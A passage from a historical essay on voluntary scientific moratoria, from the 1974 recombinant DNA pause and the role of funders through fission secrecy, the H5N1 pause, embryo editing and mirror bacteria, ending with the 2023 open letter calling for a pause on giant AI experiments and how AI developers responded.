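The agency was also the main sponsor of the Asilomar conference. The Cancer Letter, a newsletter, reported that officials from the agency's institutes met after Berg's call, and that the National Cancer Institute offered laboratories for testing whether the hazard was real. But the government did not formally establish the advisory committee that the signers had requested until 7 October, and by mid-December the committee had still not met.

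Berg complained that month about the delay. He feared that with nothing to show by the conference, it would be hard to persuade scientists to keep waiting. He evidently thought the pause depended on persuasion, since he would have had less reason to worry if it depended on grants. Lamont-Havers blamed the delay on the law governing federal advisory committees. He added that the NIH could move as fast as Britain's Medical Research Council (MRC) only if it acted "unilaterally", without first seeking agreement from scientists outside the government.

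The journals did even less. *Science*, *Nature* and the Academy's *Proceedings* printed the letter, and *Nature* also printed Anderson's complaint about it. No history of the episode mentions an editor who refused, or threatened to refuse, a paper because its authors had broken the pause. Such a threat would have had little time to work, because a biologist who did a forbidden experiment in November would probably not have had a paper ready until after the conference, though he might still have expected hostile referees.

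### Britain: a ban by letter, then a law

British scientists had early warning. In June 1974 the biochemist Hans Kornberg told Berg that he had already shown the Singer-Söll letter to a couple of committees (Kornberg 1974). The MRC, which ran its own laboratories, began to consider an official response before the Berg letter appeared. In July the MRC sent its laboratory directors confidential letters "effectively banning" the experiments the signers had listed, according to *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology* (Russell 1984). An instruction from an employer is much closer to an order than the NIH's caution was. Because the letters were confidential, British scientists would have appeared to outsiders to be complying by choice.

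Russell thinks a recent accident helps explain the speed. In March 1973 a technician in London fell ill after watching someone harvest smallpox virus in a research laboratory. Doctors suspected meningitis and put her on a public ward. She recovered, but two people visiting the patient in the next bed caught smallpox and died. When the Berg letter arrived, British officials were already reviewing how laboratories handled dangerous microbes.

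On 26 July the Advisory Board for the Research Councils, which advised the government on science, announced a working party under Lord Ashby. Fredrickson credits the MRC with setting it up, but Hansard (1975), the record of Parliament, shows that the Board did. On 5 November Ashby (1974) told Berg that his colleagues agreed the pause had been valuable because it had made scientists take stock of the risks. He did not suggest that it had prevented any accident. He also stressed that his report would be a discussion paper, not a final policy.

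Two weeks later Brenner (1974) passed on the unofficial news that the working party would allow all the experiments with the normal precautions for handling bacteria. He also described a "rather disturbing" conversation with an official at the MRC, where people did not know whether the Asilomar conference was sponsored by the NIH or the Academy, or was a private meeting. Brenner advised Berg to make any official backing very clear so that critics could not dismiss the results as the opinion of whoever attended.

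Ashby's working party reported in January 1975. It wanted the interruption to be "no more than a pause", with work continuing under rigorous safeguards, and it considered legal control unreasonably difficult. *New Scientist* headed its comment "Not Good Enough", because the working party had not asked for even a voluntary pause while the safeguards were being developed. The MRC had restrained British biologists in July 1974, but by the winter the official advisers were readier to let work resume than the scientists who met at Asilomar in February.

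British restrictions outlasted the pause. In August 1975 Fred Mulley, the education secretary, appointed a second working party, under Sir Robert Williams, to write a code of practice. Until it reported, he asked the research councils and others not to proceed with work that might be seriously hazardous. Some scientists had already lost patience. About a hundred scientists had met in Oxford that July, and Russell cites a *Nature* editorial suggesting that people there had conceded that some work had begun. He does not say which experiments these were. They may have been permitted, but if any were not, a funder's disapproval had failed to stop them.

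Williams's group proposed a central committee to examine every planned experiment. This committee, the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, began work in late 1976. Its 19 members included four trade unionists and four representatives of the public. Laboratories did not yet have to consult it, but by February 1978 it had received 102 proposals from 27 centres, some of them industrial.

The law took longer because people disagreed about what it should cover. The new Health and Safety Commission first proposed to regulate anything "intended to alter, or likely to alter, the genetic constitution of any organism". Critics pointed out that this could include making yoghurt and having children. Notification became compulsory on 1 August 1978, four years after the letter, and by then many laboratories were already doing what the law required. Hoechst UK (1978), a drug company, told Berg that Britain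 would be the first country to control genetic manipulation by law, and complained that the rules were hindering research and discouraging investment.

### France, Japan and Australia

Philippe Kourilsky of the Pasteur Institute in Paris is the clearest case of a scientist whose funder intervened. In June 1974 he asked a French state research agency to fund a two-part programme whose second part involved recombinant DNA. The agency approved the grant after the Berg letter appeared but advised him orally not to use the money for gene splicing, and he postponed that work.

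Kourilsky seems to have had reasons to stop beyond his grant, even though he disliked the timing of the publicity around the letter. After stopping, he contacted the ten or so other French scientists likely to want to do such research, and together they asked the government to set up some form of control. He seems to have wanted clear rules that applied to everyone, which the grant alone did not provide.

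The table compares what Russell and the American records show for five countries.

| Country | Official or professional action during the pause | Later control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | NIH told its own staff and contractors to comply and cautioned grantees | Condition of federal grants from 1976 |
| Britain | MRC effectively banned the experiments in its laboratories | Compulsory notification from 1978 |
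| France | State agencies attached advice to a grant and reviewed others | Agreement between the government and research institutions |
| Japan | The Genetics Society discussed the letter and sought an official study | National guidelines |
| Australia | The Academy of Science set up a committee to alert scientists | Voluntary rules, with some support from grant agencies |

As far as Russell's account shows, no funder in Japan or Australia banned the experiments during the pause, and nobody is known to have broken the pause in either country. This would be strong evidence against the sceptic if many laboratories in either country had been ready to do the experiments, but probably few were. The Australians later justified relying on voluntary rules by saying that the scientists involved were so few, and so easy to identify, that pressure from colleagues should be enough. That reasoning would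 also have applied in 1974.

Russell surveyed 32 countries and found that by about 1980 most enforced their rules through research funding and few had passed new laws. This is good evidence of how governments chose to control the work once they had rules, but most adopted those rules after the pause ended.

### The fear of legislation

From the first weeks of the pause, some scientists worried that politicians would write rules for their laboratories, a fear Cohen expressed in a memo of 27 August 1974. Four days earlier, Lederberg (1974), in *DNA Biohazards*, had written to the director of the NIH, praising the main thrust of Berg's work but objecting that people were presenting self-regulation in science as new. This implied that scientists had been irresponsible until then, he wrote, and critics had been quick to seize on the point. In Europe, according to EMBO, its leaders worried that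 unwarranted fear of the new organisms would lead to burdensome regulation.

Before the letter came out, the fear of legislation was a reason not to publish it. Afterwards it became a reason to comply, because a public breach would have given politicians an excellent argument for a law. A biologist who thought he could hide a forbidden experiment had little to lose, since a secret experiment would not bring a law any closer. The fear probably influenced him through his colleagues, who had good reason to be furious if he were caught, because a law would have hurt everyone in the field.

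The fear of outside regulation was reasonable. Senator Edward Kennedy held a hearing on genetic engineering in April 1975, two months after the Asilomar conference. In July 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, Alfred Vellucci, announced a three-month halt to the riskier experiments in the city, which is home to Harvard and MIT. The city appointed a review board, which heard evidence for four months and then recommended letting the work proceed under the NIH's rules plus several stricter rules of its own. By February 1977 New York, California and New Jersey were considering laws or regulations. Members of Congress also proposed federal legislation, but it did not pass.

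### The lawyers' evening

Legal liability came up late. On the first day of the Asilomar conference, Harold Green, a Washington lawyer, told the scientists that the government would ultimately decide policy on their work. He consoled them by saying that all institutions are imperfect and that the government "is the most imperfect". On the third evening, Daniel Singer, a lawyer married to Maxine Singer, introduced two law professors who went further. Alexander Capron of the University of Pennsylvania argued that some regulation was necessary, and that the public and its government would insist on having a say.

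Roger Dworkin of Indiana University then explained how an injured person might sue. A court could find a scientist negligent for failing to take reasonable care, or hold him strictly liable for the harm however careful he had been. Dworkin also discussed compensation for injured laboratory workers and the powers of the federal workplace safety agency. He suggested in passing that even the secretary of labor might have the final word on recombinant DNA research, and the idea came up several more times that evening.

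According to Fredrickson, the lawyers' talks made the scientists more determined to unite and finish the job themselves. The organisers realised that the statement they would write overnight had to be definitive. The lawyers may well have helped produce the next day's large majority, and they probably made strict precautions easier to accept.

The lawyers' talks cannot explain why scientists kept the pause, because they came on its last night. If biologists had been keeping to it for fear of lawsuits, Dworkin's talk would hardly have shocked them so much.

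### From a request to a condition of grants

The NIH's advisory committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules, then took more than a year to turn it into detailed ones. Hogness, who had signed the 1974 letter, led the first drafting group. In July, eight of the committee's twelve members met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, and loosened his draft.

The chairman, DeWitt Stetten, left thinking they had reached a consensus. He then received what he called "a flood of letters", most of them asking for stricter rules. About fifty people signed a petition, started at a meeting at Cold Spring Harbor, for the second-highest level of containment for all work with mammal DNA and more committee members who did not do such experiments. Berg preferred the draft from before Woods Hole. Curtiss thought the new version was "contrary to the spirit of the Asilomar meeting", and Falkow, a committee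 member who had missed the meeting, objected too. Stetten appointed a second drafting group under the biophysicist Elizabeth Kutter, and in December the committee settled on tighter rules.

This episode suggests that scientists were not only doing what their funder wanted. The funder's committee had proposed looser rules, and many scientists complained that they were too loose. Some of the complaints came from people outside the field, but Berg, Curtiss and Falkow also complained, and all three had a stake in the research.

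On 23 June 1976 the NIH (1976) released its *Guidelines*, which took effect that day for its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors. For the first time, it was clear that an American biologist could lose funding for doing a forbidden experiment. Control was still looser than in Britain, where inspectors could visit a laboratory unannounced. The NIH left most of the checking to researchers and local committees.

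The *Guidelines* did not bind companies working with their own money, but some followed them anyway. According to Fornell, Grady, a representative of the drug company Upjohn, said in 1977 that the *Guidelines* were shaping the direction of its work, particularly by requiring *E. coli*, but were not holding it back. He was confident that Upjohn could convince the NIH or another federal regulator that its research was safe. A company that expects regulation has good reason to behave well beforehand. It would also be in a weak position if it ignored the published rules and someone then fell ill. British officials similarly thought that if a laboratory rejected their advisory group's non-binding advice and something went wrong, a court would probably ask why.

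Making the rules a condition of grants did not guarantee that scientists would follow them. The San Francisco insulin group was already bound by the rules when it used an uncertified plasmid in 1977. Russell also mentions an American who broke them by experimenting on a human patient in Israel, then broke them again in Italy.

### Compliance before enforcement

Grace describes scientists keeping the pause in 1974 and the NIH later making compliance with rules a condition of its funding. If compliance came first, enforcement cannot have caused it. This argument is convincing for the United States. Curtiss promised to stop his experiments on 6 August, more than four months before Lamont-Havers described the NIH's steps to Berg. Boyer's laboratory even shelved clones of human DNA, though neither the signers nor any known funder had told it to stop making them.

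The argument fails for Britain. The MRC acted the same month the letter appeared, so nobody can tell what scientists in its laboratories would have done on their own.

Even in the United States, a funder can influence people without threatening them. The NIH awarded grants largely on the advice of other scientists in the same field. A biologist who broke the pause would eventually have needed a new grant, and some of the people judging his application might have been colleagues who had waited. He would not have needed a warning to see that, in a field this small, losing his colleagues' respect could mean losing his funding.

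The agencies also made it easier to wait. A grantee who put off a Type 2 experiment could tell the NIH that he was following a recommendation it had endorsed, so he had little reason to fear that a year with fewer results would count against him. The funders did not force reluctant scientists to stop, and not pressing them to continue was probably their most important contribution in America.

The signers knew that some funders might want the experiments done. Russell found that two drafts of the letter had ended with a paragraph urging citizens, scientists and officials to prevent the use of the new techniques in biological weapons. Watson later said the group removed it because the subject would involve secret data and because nobody believed "our moratorium" would stop the CIA or the army if they wanted to do such work.

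## Do other scientific pauses support the same explanation?

The scientists who signed the 1974 letter did the experiments themselves, their field was small, their request was short and narrow, and funders approved. Because all these conditions held at once, the 1974 pause alone can't show which of them mattered. Other scientists have tried to hold back dangerous work under different conditions. Physicists tried to keep discoveries about nuclear fission secret in 1939 and again in 1940, and influenza researchers paused some experiments in 2012. Biologists have called for restraint over edited human embryos since 2015 and over mirror-image bacteria since 2024.

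### Fission, 1939

In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split, or fission, released enough new neutrons to split more nuclei, the result would be a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee working informally at Columbia University, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject, but he did not ask anyone to stop experimenting. Published papers are public, so a breach would have been easy to spot.

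Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs the attempt from letters, cables and interviews. Only two groups were then doing the crucial experiment, testing whether fission releases neutrons. One, at Columbia, included Szilard and the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi. Frédéric Joliot-Curie led the other in Paris, with Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski. Both groups wrongly believed that physicists everywhere were racing to do the same experiment.

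On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie that he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. Fermi, whose response to the idea had been "Nuts!", wrote to Paris two days later that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was. He did not mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the plan, and in March they published the finding that fission releases neutrons.

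The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. Fermi disliked secrecy but went along with the majority, and he asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to hold back their papers. At the end of March Victor Weisskopf, a friend of Halban's, cabled Paris to ask the French to do the same. Under his proposal, authors would still send their papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

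The plan quickly won support from two leading British physicists and from a group in Washington, which promised to withhold its future papers. Niels Bohr, the most eminent physicist involved, doubted that the plan would work but drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait.

Joliot-Curie refused. Around 5 April he cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable" but came too late, because a news agency had already reported the Washington group's work on neutrons. Szilard replied that those neutrons were a harmless side effect. On 7 April the French sent *Nature* an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Its publication two weeks later convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility and prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

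Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's 1945 account of the bomb project, attributes the French refusal to a single letter in the *Physical Review*. Weart's explanation is fuller and more convincing because it draws on what the French remembered. They believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. They hoped to develop nuclear power and feared they would have trouble raising money for it if others published first. They also doubted that manuscripts circulating in four countries could be kept from the Germans.

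Above all, the French found it hard to believe that everyone would keep such an unusual pact when, as far as they knew, only two refugees were urging it. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have seemed more plausible. The French had received a letter from Fermi, but it gave them good reason to think he would publish. Berg avoided this problem in 1974 by getting Cohen and Boyer, the people most likely to go ahead, to sign the moratorium letter.

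The failure also shows a weakness of small fields, where each refusal matters more. Most of the leading physicists in three countries had accepted the agreement, but when Joliot-Curie refused, the effort at self-censorship "largely collapsed", according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, and Columbia's papers went to press.

### Fission, 1940

A year later American physicists succeeded. Most of them had not changed their minds about secrecy in principle, but Europe was at war.

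The fighting had already ended open publication in France, Britain and Germany. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *World War II*, Kowarski recalls that he and Fermi had carried on "a kind of collaboration by publication", which stopped in about September 1939. The United States was still neutral, and its government left the matter to the scientists. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that they censor themselves as they thought necessary.

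Szilard had begun with his own work, asking the *Physical Review* in February to delay his paper on how to build a nuclear reactor. He then persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis, and the Princeton physicist Louis Turner to delay a paper predicting that reactors could make a new fissionable element, later called plutonium. Because withholding work would hurt young physicists who had not yet made a name for themselves more than others, Szilard proposed a fund to compensate them. Nobody seems to have raised this idea in 1974.

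Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, but he agreed when a senior colleague asked. Weart thinks withholding it may have affected the war. German physicists got the measurement wrong later that year and gave up on carbon, which would have been a practical material for their reactors.

These were still private favours, and they did not stop every sensitive paper. In June the *Physical Review* published a paper by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson on element 93, which decays into plutonium. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Abelson, who was editing *Science* when it printed the Berg letter in 1974, had not seen any connection between the work and fission weapons.

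Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, closed the gaps by asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. He did this as chairman of a new National Research Council subcommittee. The subcommittee cleared the harmless papers for publication and circulated the rest to a limited number of researchers. Breit told the editors he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the censorship was complete in the United States, and no government official had taken part.

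Breit's scheme had no end date and covered a whole subject, so it was neither short nor narrow. It had a practical advantage over Weisskopf's failed plan of 1939 because it relied on a few journal editors instead of the self-control of every physicist. Both plans protected authors' claims to have been first.

The war probably mattered more than either. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier, but that they were now "essentially on a war basis". The physicists also gave up much less than the biologists of 1974, because they could carry on with their experiments. They kept quiet partly so that Germany would not get a bomb first. Their success is good evidence that scientists will keep a secret from an enemy, but it provides little evidence about whether they would give up the work itself.

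### Influenza, 2012

The influenza pause was modelled partly on the 1974 one. In late 2011, Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin and Tokyo asked journals to publish experiments on H5N1, a bird flu virus. Epstein (2025) explains in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the virus had killed more than half of the few people who had caught it but did not spread from person to person. Both groups had produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out some of the details, and a worldwide argument followed.

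On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced that they would stop such work for 60 days. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012), from a news service at the University of Minnesota, reports that the signers would do no research that led to H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals, and no experiments with the live viruses already shown to spread between ferrets. These terms were at least as clear as the Berg letter's, and they included an end date.

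Unlike Berg's group, who had raised the alarm about experiments in their own field, the influenza researchers were responding to an alarm that other people had raised. They used their letter to assure the public that the work had been safe, and they wanted time to explain its benefits. Fouchier acknowledged that they had worried the government might step in, and he called it "a pity that it has come to this." So scientists may pause work they don't believe is dangerous because they expect someone else to stop them otherwise.

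The NIH, which had paid for both studies, also supported the pause. On the day of the announcement, its director said that the American agencies conducting or funding such research would abide by the pause too. Influenza researchers with NIH grants therefore knew their funder's position from the first day, whereas in 1974 the agency had taken five months to tell Berg what it was doing.

The pause lasted a year instead of the promised 60 days. In October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), three of its leaders, argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that it had gone on long enough, and in January 2013 forty scientists declared it over. The 1974 pause had left open whether scientists would wait beyond the date they had in mind. These researchers did, but they had less reason to hurry than it seems, because those with American grants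 could not have gone back to work anyway.

There is some evidence that people kept to the pause. CIDRAP's *Study* describes a paper from the Harbin Veterinary Research Institute in China on hybrids of H5N1 and another influenza virus. The Harbin team said it had done all the experiments before the pause began. Outsiders had only the team's word for this, but the team evidently expected readers to ask when the work was done. No comparable statement about dates survives from 1974.

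The end of the pause separates the effect of the scientists' promise from the effect of their funding, which are usually hard to tell apart. While the pause lasted, either could have been holding back both Fouchier and Kawaoka. According to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), Fouchier planned to restart, within weeks, the part of his work that the NIH did not fund. Kawaoka had signed the same letters and was just as eager to restart, but he had to wait for the American government to finish its funding rules. After the promise lapsed, funding alone still held back Kawaoka and part of Fouchier's work.

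Critics thought the signers had ended the pause too soon. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision "premature and irresponsible" because no independent body had weighed the risks against the benefits. An editorial in *Nature* agreed that this still hadn't been done. The signers could reply that they had never promised to wait for such an assessment. They had paused to explain their work and give governments time to review their rules, and they judged for themselves that they had done enough of both. The Asilomar conference had also let scientists resume work before anyone had properly measured the hazards.

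The American government imposed the next pause itself. In 2014 its own laboratories mishandled anthrax and influenza samples and found forgotten vials of smallpox virus. None of these accidents involved experiments like Fouchier and Kawaoka's, but they made promises about safety harder to believe. On 17 October the White House stopped new funding for work that might make influenza or two dangerous coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible. The announcement surprised many researchers, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. Even this pause was partly voluntary. The government stopped work under contract but only asked scientists with existing grants to pause, according to an explanation from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office.

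By then Fouchier and Kawaoka had changed sides, as Watson had between 1974 and 1975. When a group of scientists called for limits on creating potential pandemic viruses, the two men joined a rival group, Scientists for Science, which argued that such research was safe and essential. The health department kept its funding pause for more than three years, ending it in December 2017, whereas the researchers' own pause had lasted one year.

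A funder's rules can also miss research that they are meant to cover. Epstein reports that the health department reviewed only four projects in the seven years after 2017. In a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 respondents said that their institutions did research that might fall under the policy. Many of them may have misunderstood the definition, but if they didn't, the government never saw most of the work it meant to review.

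The H5N1 pause partly answers Rees, who doubted that scientists could repeat the restraint of the 1970s. The Federation of American Scientists' *Science and Security* lists signers from the United States, China, Japan, Canada and several European countries. But the number of people who could do this work was still small, and companies had little stake in it, so the pause doesn't test his worry about commercial pressure.

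### Edited embryos, 2015 to 2019

Far more people could edit a human embryo. The gene-editing tool CRISPR, which biologists developed from 2012, is cheap and fairly easy to use. Anyone with CRISPR and the ordinary skills of a fertility clinic could try to make a baby with altered DNA, and the child would pass the changes on to its descendants.

In March 2015 eighteen scientists, lawyers and ethicists published an appeal in *Science*. They included Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's inventors, and two signers of the 1974 letter, Berg and Baltimore. The group wanted to "strongly discourage" anyone from using CRISPR to make gene-edited babies while society discussed the consequences. In Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*, the law professor Hank Greely wrote that this might become a third Asilomar. He counted a 2010 meeting on altering the climate as the second.

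An international meeting followed in Washington that December, chaired by Baltimore. Its organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to make edited babies until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus". They set no date and did not explain how anyone would recognise such a consensus, so a scientist could wait forever or decide for himself that it had been reached.

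In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born the next year. Baltimore called the experiment a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

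The act was as clearly defined as those in the Berg letter, and the request was just as narrow, since it left laboratory research on embryos alone. Doudna and her colleagues knew the technique as well as anyone, but unlike the Berg letter's signers, there is no sign that they had been planning to do what they asked others not to do, which was to make babies with it. They were not giving up an experiment of their own, so their promise gave no reassurance to somebody like He, who wanted to be first. The Berg letter would have been equally weak if none of its signers had been planning the experiments it asked scientists to put off.

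Nobody controlled a material that He Jiankui needed, either, in the way that Cohen had controlled his plasmid. He could get the tools easily and recruit couples himself. Several American scientists knew something about his plans, and some advised him against them, but none warned the public. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco had been just as reluctant to report a colleague.

The appeals may have prevented some attempts. Hundreds of laboratories could probably have done what He did, and no one else has shown that they have. But many countries had laws against it and most scientists had no wish to try, so it is hard to say how much the appeals contributed. Greely's example of human cloning suggests that a formal pause may not be necessary. Scientists almost universally condemned the cloning of babies, and several governments banned it, but Greely could recall no formal call for a moratorium.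 A few people on the fringes said they had cloned babies, and Greely saw no good reason to believe them.

Four months after He's announcement, eighteen people from seven countries, again including Berg, called in *Nature* for a moratorium. They suggested a fixed period, perhaps five years, in which no country would permit edited babies. After that, each country could decide for itself, provided that it gave public notice and consulted others. Berg's move from asking scientists to make a promise to one another in 1974 to asking governments to commit themselves in 2019 suggests that he no longer thought a promise among scientists was enough, at least for this technology.

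Governments did not adopt the plan. That June a Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said he wanted to implant edited embryos. The Russian health ministry called this premature, and he has not reported any births. In 2025 at least two American start-ups announced they were working towards embryo editing, so the field now has the commercial pressure that Rees feared.

### Mirror-image bacteria, 2024 to 2026

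Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses only right-handed DNA, for example. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to stop it, and so might the viruses and other microbes that normally keep bacteria in check. If it escaped and could find enough food, it might spread almost without limit.

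Nobody can make mirror bacteria yet. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, thinks scientists might be able to in ten to 30 years. According to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, a group of 38 scientists warned of the danger in December 2024. Their article in *Science* argued that no one should create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe, and that funders should refuse to pay for attempts. One author, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

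Her decision resembles Berg's in 1971, but "Confronting risks of mirror life" went further than his later letter. It included no date or plan for a meeting to lift the restriction, and it put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to go ahead.

Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that no research group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism, although the European Union, the United States and China have all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. That is encouraging but proves little so far, because nobody could have made one. Adamala gave up a research programme and perhaps some fame, while most biologists have given up work they could not have finished for a decade or more.

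The early timing may still prove to be the warning's main strength. Weart quotes Szilard's 1935 complaint that action would seem premature to many people "until it will be too late to take any action". The mirror biologists spoke up when there was no product to lose and no rival about to finish first. Scientists will give up more by waiting as the work gets easier. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board noted that laboratories had already made several of the necessary parts, and that further progress could let a wider range of people attempt the rest.

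Deciding where to stop is harder. Mirror versions of single molecules could make useful drugs, because they seem to last longer in the body. Other biologists are trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch, which is not in itself work on mirror life. Ireland reports that a group of experts, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, warned at the end of 2025 that such research might lead to a mirror cell. If scientists stop only at the last step, many laboratories may eventually be one step from a mirror cell, but stopping earlier means giving up work that people want now. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) describes scientists pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions.

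On 20 July, the United States Government (2026) issued a policy that bars federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous, which a footnote says includes creating mirror organisms. Researchers who fail to recognise and report forbidden work can lose their federal life-science funding for up to five years. This is a far stronger measure than the NIH took in 1974, when it only cautioned its grantees, and it came before anyone could create a mirror organism.

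It has two gaps. The government concedes in another footnote that it would need new legislation to stop all such work, including privately funded research. The Chinese report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026) says that no government had passed a law against mirror life by September 2026, and that scientists disagree about whether to ban the research at this stage.

The policy may also reduce goodwill toward the cause by grouping mirror life with a broad range of work on existing diseases. A microbiologist who would happily promise never to make a mirror bacterium may resent a rule that also stops research on tuberculosis. The American Society for Microbiology, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, objected that shutting down several of the covered categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks.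 According to the Chinese report, 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain suspended, about half of them related to tuberculosis.

### Comparing the cases

The table sets these cases beside the 1974 pause. Several entries are judgements that another reader might make differently.

| Case | Did the signers do the work? | People able to do it | Planned length | Funders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
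| Fission, 1939 | Some, but the French refused | Two groups | Until further notice | Not involved | Collapsed within weeks |
| Fission, 1940 | Yes | A small but growing field | No end date | Government left it to scientists | Held in the United States |
| Gene splicing, 1974 | Yes | Perhaps ten to thirty laboratories | Until hazards were better understood; conference in seven months | Mostly supportive | No known breach |
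| H5N1, 2012 | Yes, including both leading groups | Few | 60 days | NIH joined at once | Lasted a year; no known breach |
| Edited embryos, 2015 | They knew the technique but had no plans to make babies | Probably hundreds of laboratories | No end date | He worked around them | Broken by 2018 |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Some had worked towards it | Nobody yet | No end date | US federal funding barred in 2026 | Not yet tested |

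The cases best support the idea that practitioners' signatures matter if they come from the people others expect to go ahead with the work. Fouchier and Kawaoka signed in 2012, and that pause held. Joliot-Curie refused in 1939, and none of the signers in 2015 was competing with He. The 2015 signers had plenty of technical knowledge and fame, but these were not enough by themselves.

Funders look more important than they did in the 1974 case. The NIH kept Kawaoka from resuming work after his own promise to pause had ended, and its parent department's funding pause lasted three times as long as the researchers' voluntary one. But the physicists of 1940 held back without pressure from a funder, though the war gave them a strong motive.

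A small field is clearly not enough to make a pause hold, because the pause in the smallest field failed. It may still help, since the pause in the only large field in the table also failed. But that is a single case, and it would have had an even chance of failing if half of all pauses failed regardless of field size.

The cases weaken the idea that a pause has to be short. The secrecy of 1940 was open-ended, and the influenza researchers waited ten months longer than they had planned. Narrowness does not explain which pauses succeeded either. The request about embryos failed even though it was very narrow, and the censorship of 1940 succeeded even though it covered a whole subject.

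Six cases can't settle much more than this. Even if each of the four conditions were simply present or absent, they could combine in 16 ways, and the table has only six rows, one of them without a result. The cases aren't independent, since the influenza researchers were copying the 1974 pause and Berg and Baltimore helped to write the 2015 appeal. They are also all famous, and historians would probably not have recorded a scientist who quietly asked a few colleagues to stop something and was ignored. In 2015 Greely thought it impossible to draw any conclusions about such pauses from a couple of examples. The few examples since then are enough to rule out some simple explanations but not to confirm one.

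## Have the people building advanced AI agreed to anything comparable?

No AI developer is known to have agreed with its rivals to stop anything. Tens of thousands of people have signed public calls for a halt, but hardly any of them could build the technology they want stopped. In July 2026 more than a thousand people who build advanced AI signed a statement, but none promised to give up any work. Some companies have independently held back models or delayed training, which is closer to what Berg did in his own laboratory in 1971 than to the 1974 pause.

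The most ambitious calls are for a ban on superintelligence, which several frontier developers (companies able to train models at or near the current limit of capability) openly aim to build. A biologist in 1974 knew whether he was putting a toxin gene into a plasmid, but it is hard to say which experiments a superintelligence ban would cover, because the term describes how far a system would outperform humans, not how it would be built.

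### A six-month pause, 2023

At the end of March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute is an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The signers asked every AI laboratory to pause immediately, for "at least 6 months", the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the laboratories did not act quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

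The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that the request was narrow: other AI research could continue, products already on the market could stay there, and the letter was addressed to "a very small pool" of actors.

More than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed the letter by the time Fortune (2023) reported on it, and more than 30,000 eventually signed. A few signers worked at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. There seems to be no count of signers from frontier developers, but they were a tiny minority. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

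OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not comment at first on the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The letter cited OpenAI's own recent statement that "at some point" the most advanced efforts might need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. It responded, "We agree. That point is now." OpenAI had not said how anyone would recognise that point, so it could disagree that it had arrived.

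Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not present this as a response to the request. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, and later reported that the model had beaten GPT-4 on most benchmarks. Musk founded his own frontier developer, xAI, the same year he signed.

The letter therefore fails the four-part test for a binding statement, even though its request was clear. Its scope was somewhat ambiguous, because the letter covered models "more powerful" than GPT-4, the FAQs covered "larger" ones, and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size. But Google, which was able to build such a model, can hardly have doubted that the signers objected to Gemini, and it went ahead. OpenAI may have held off for six months, but apparently because it had already planned to.

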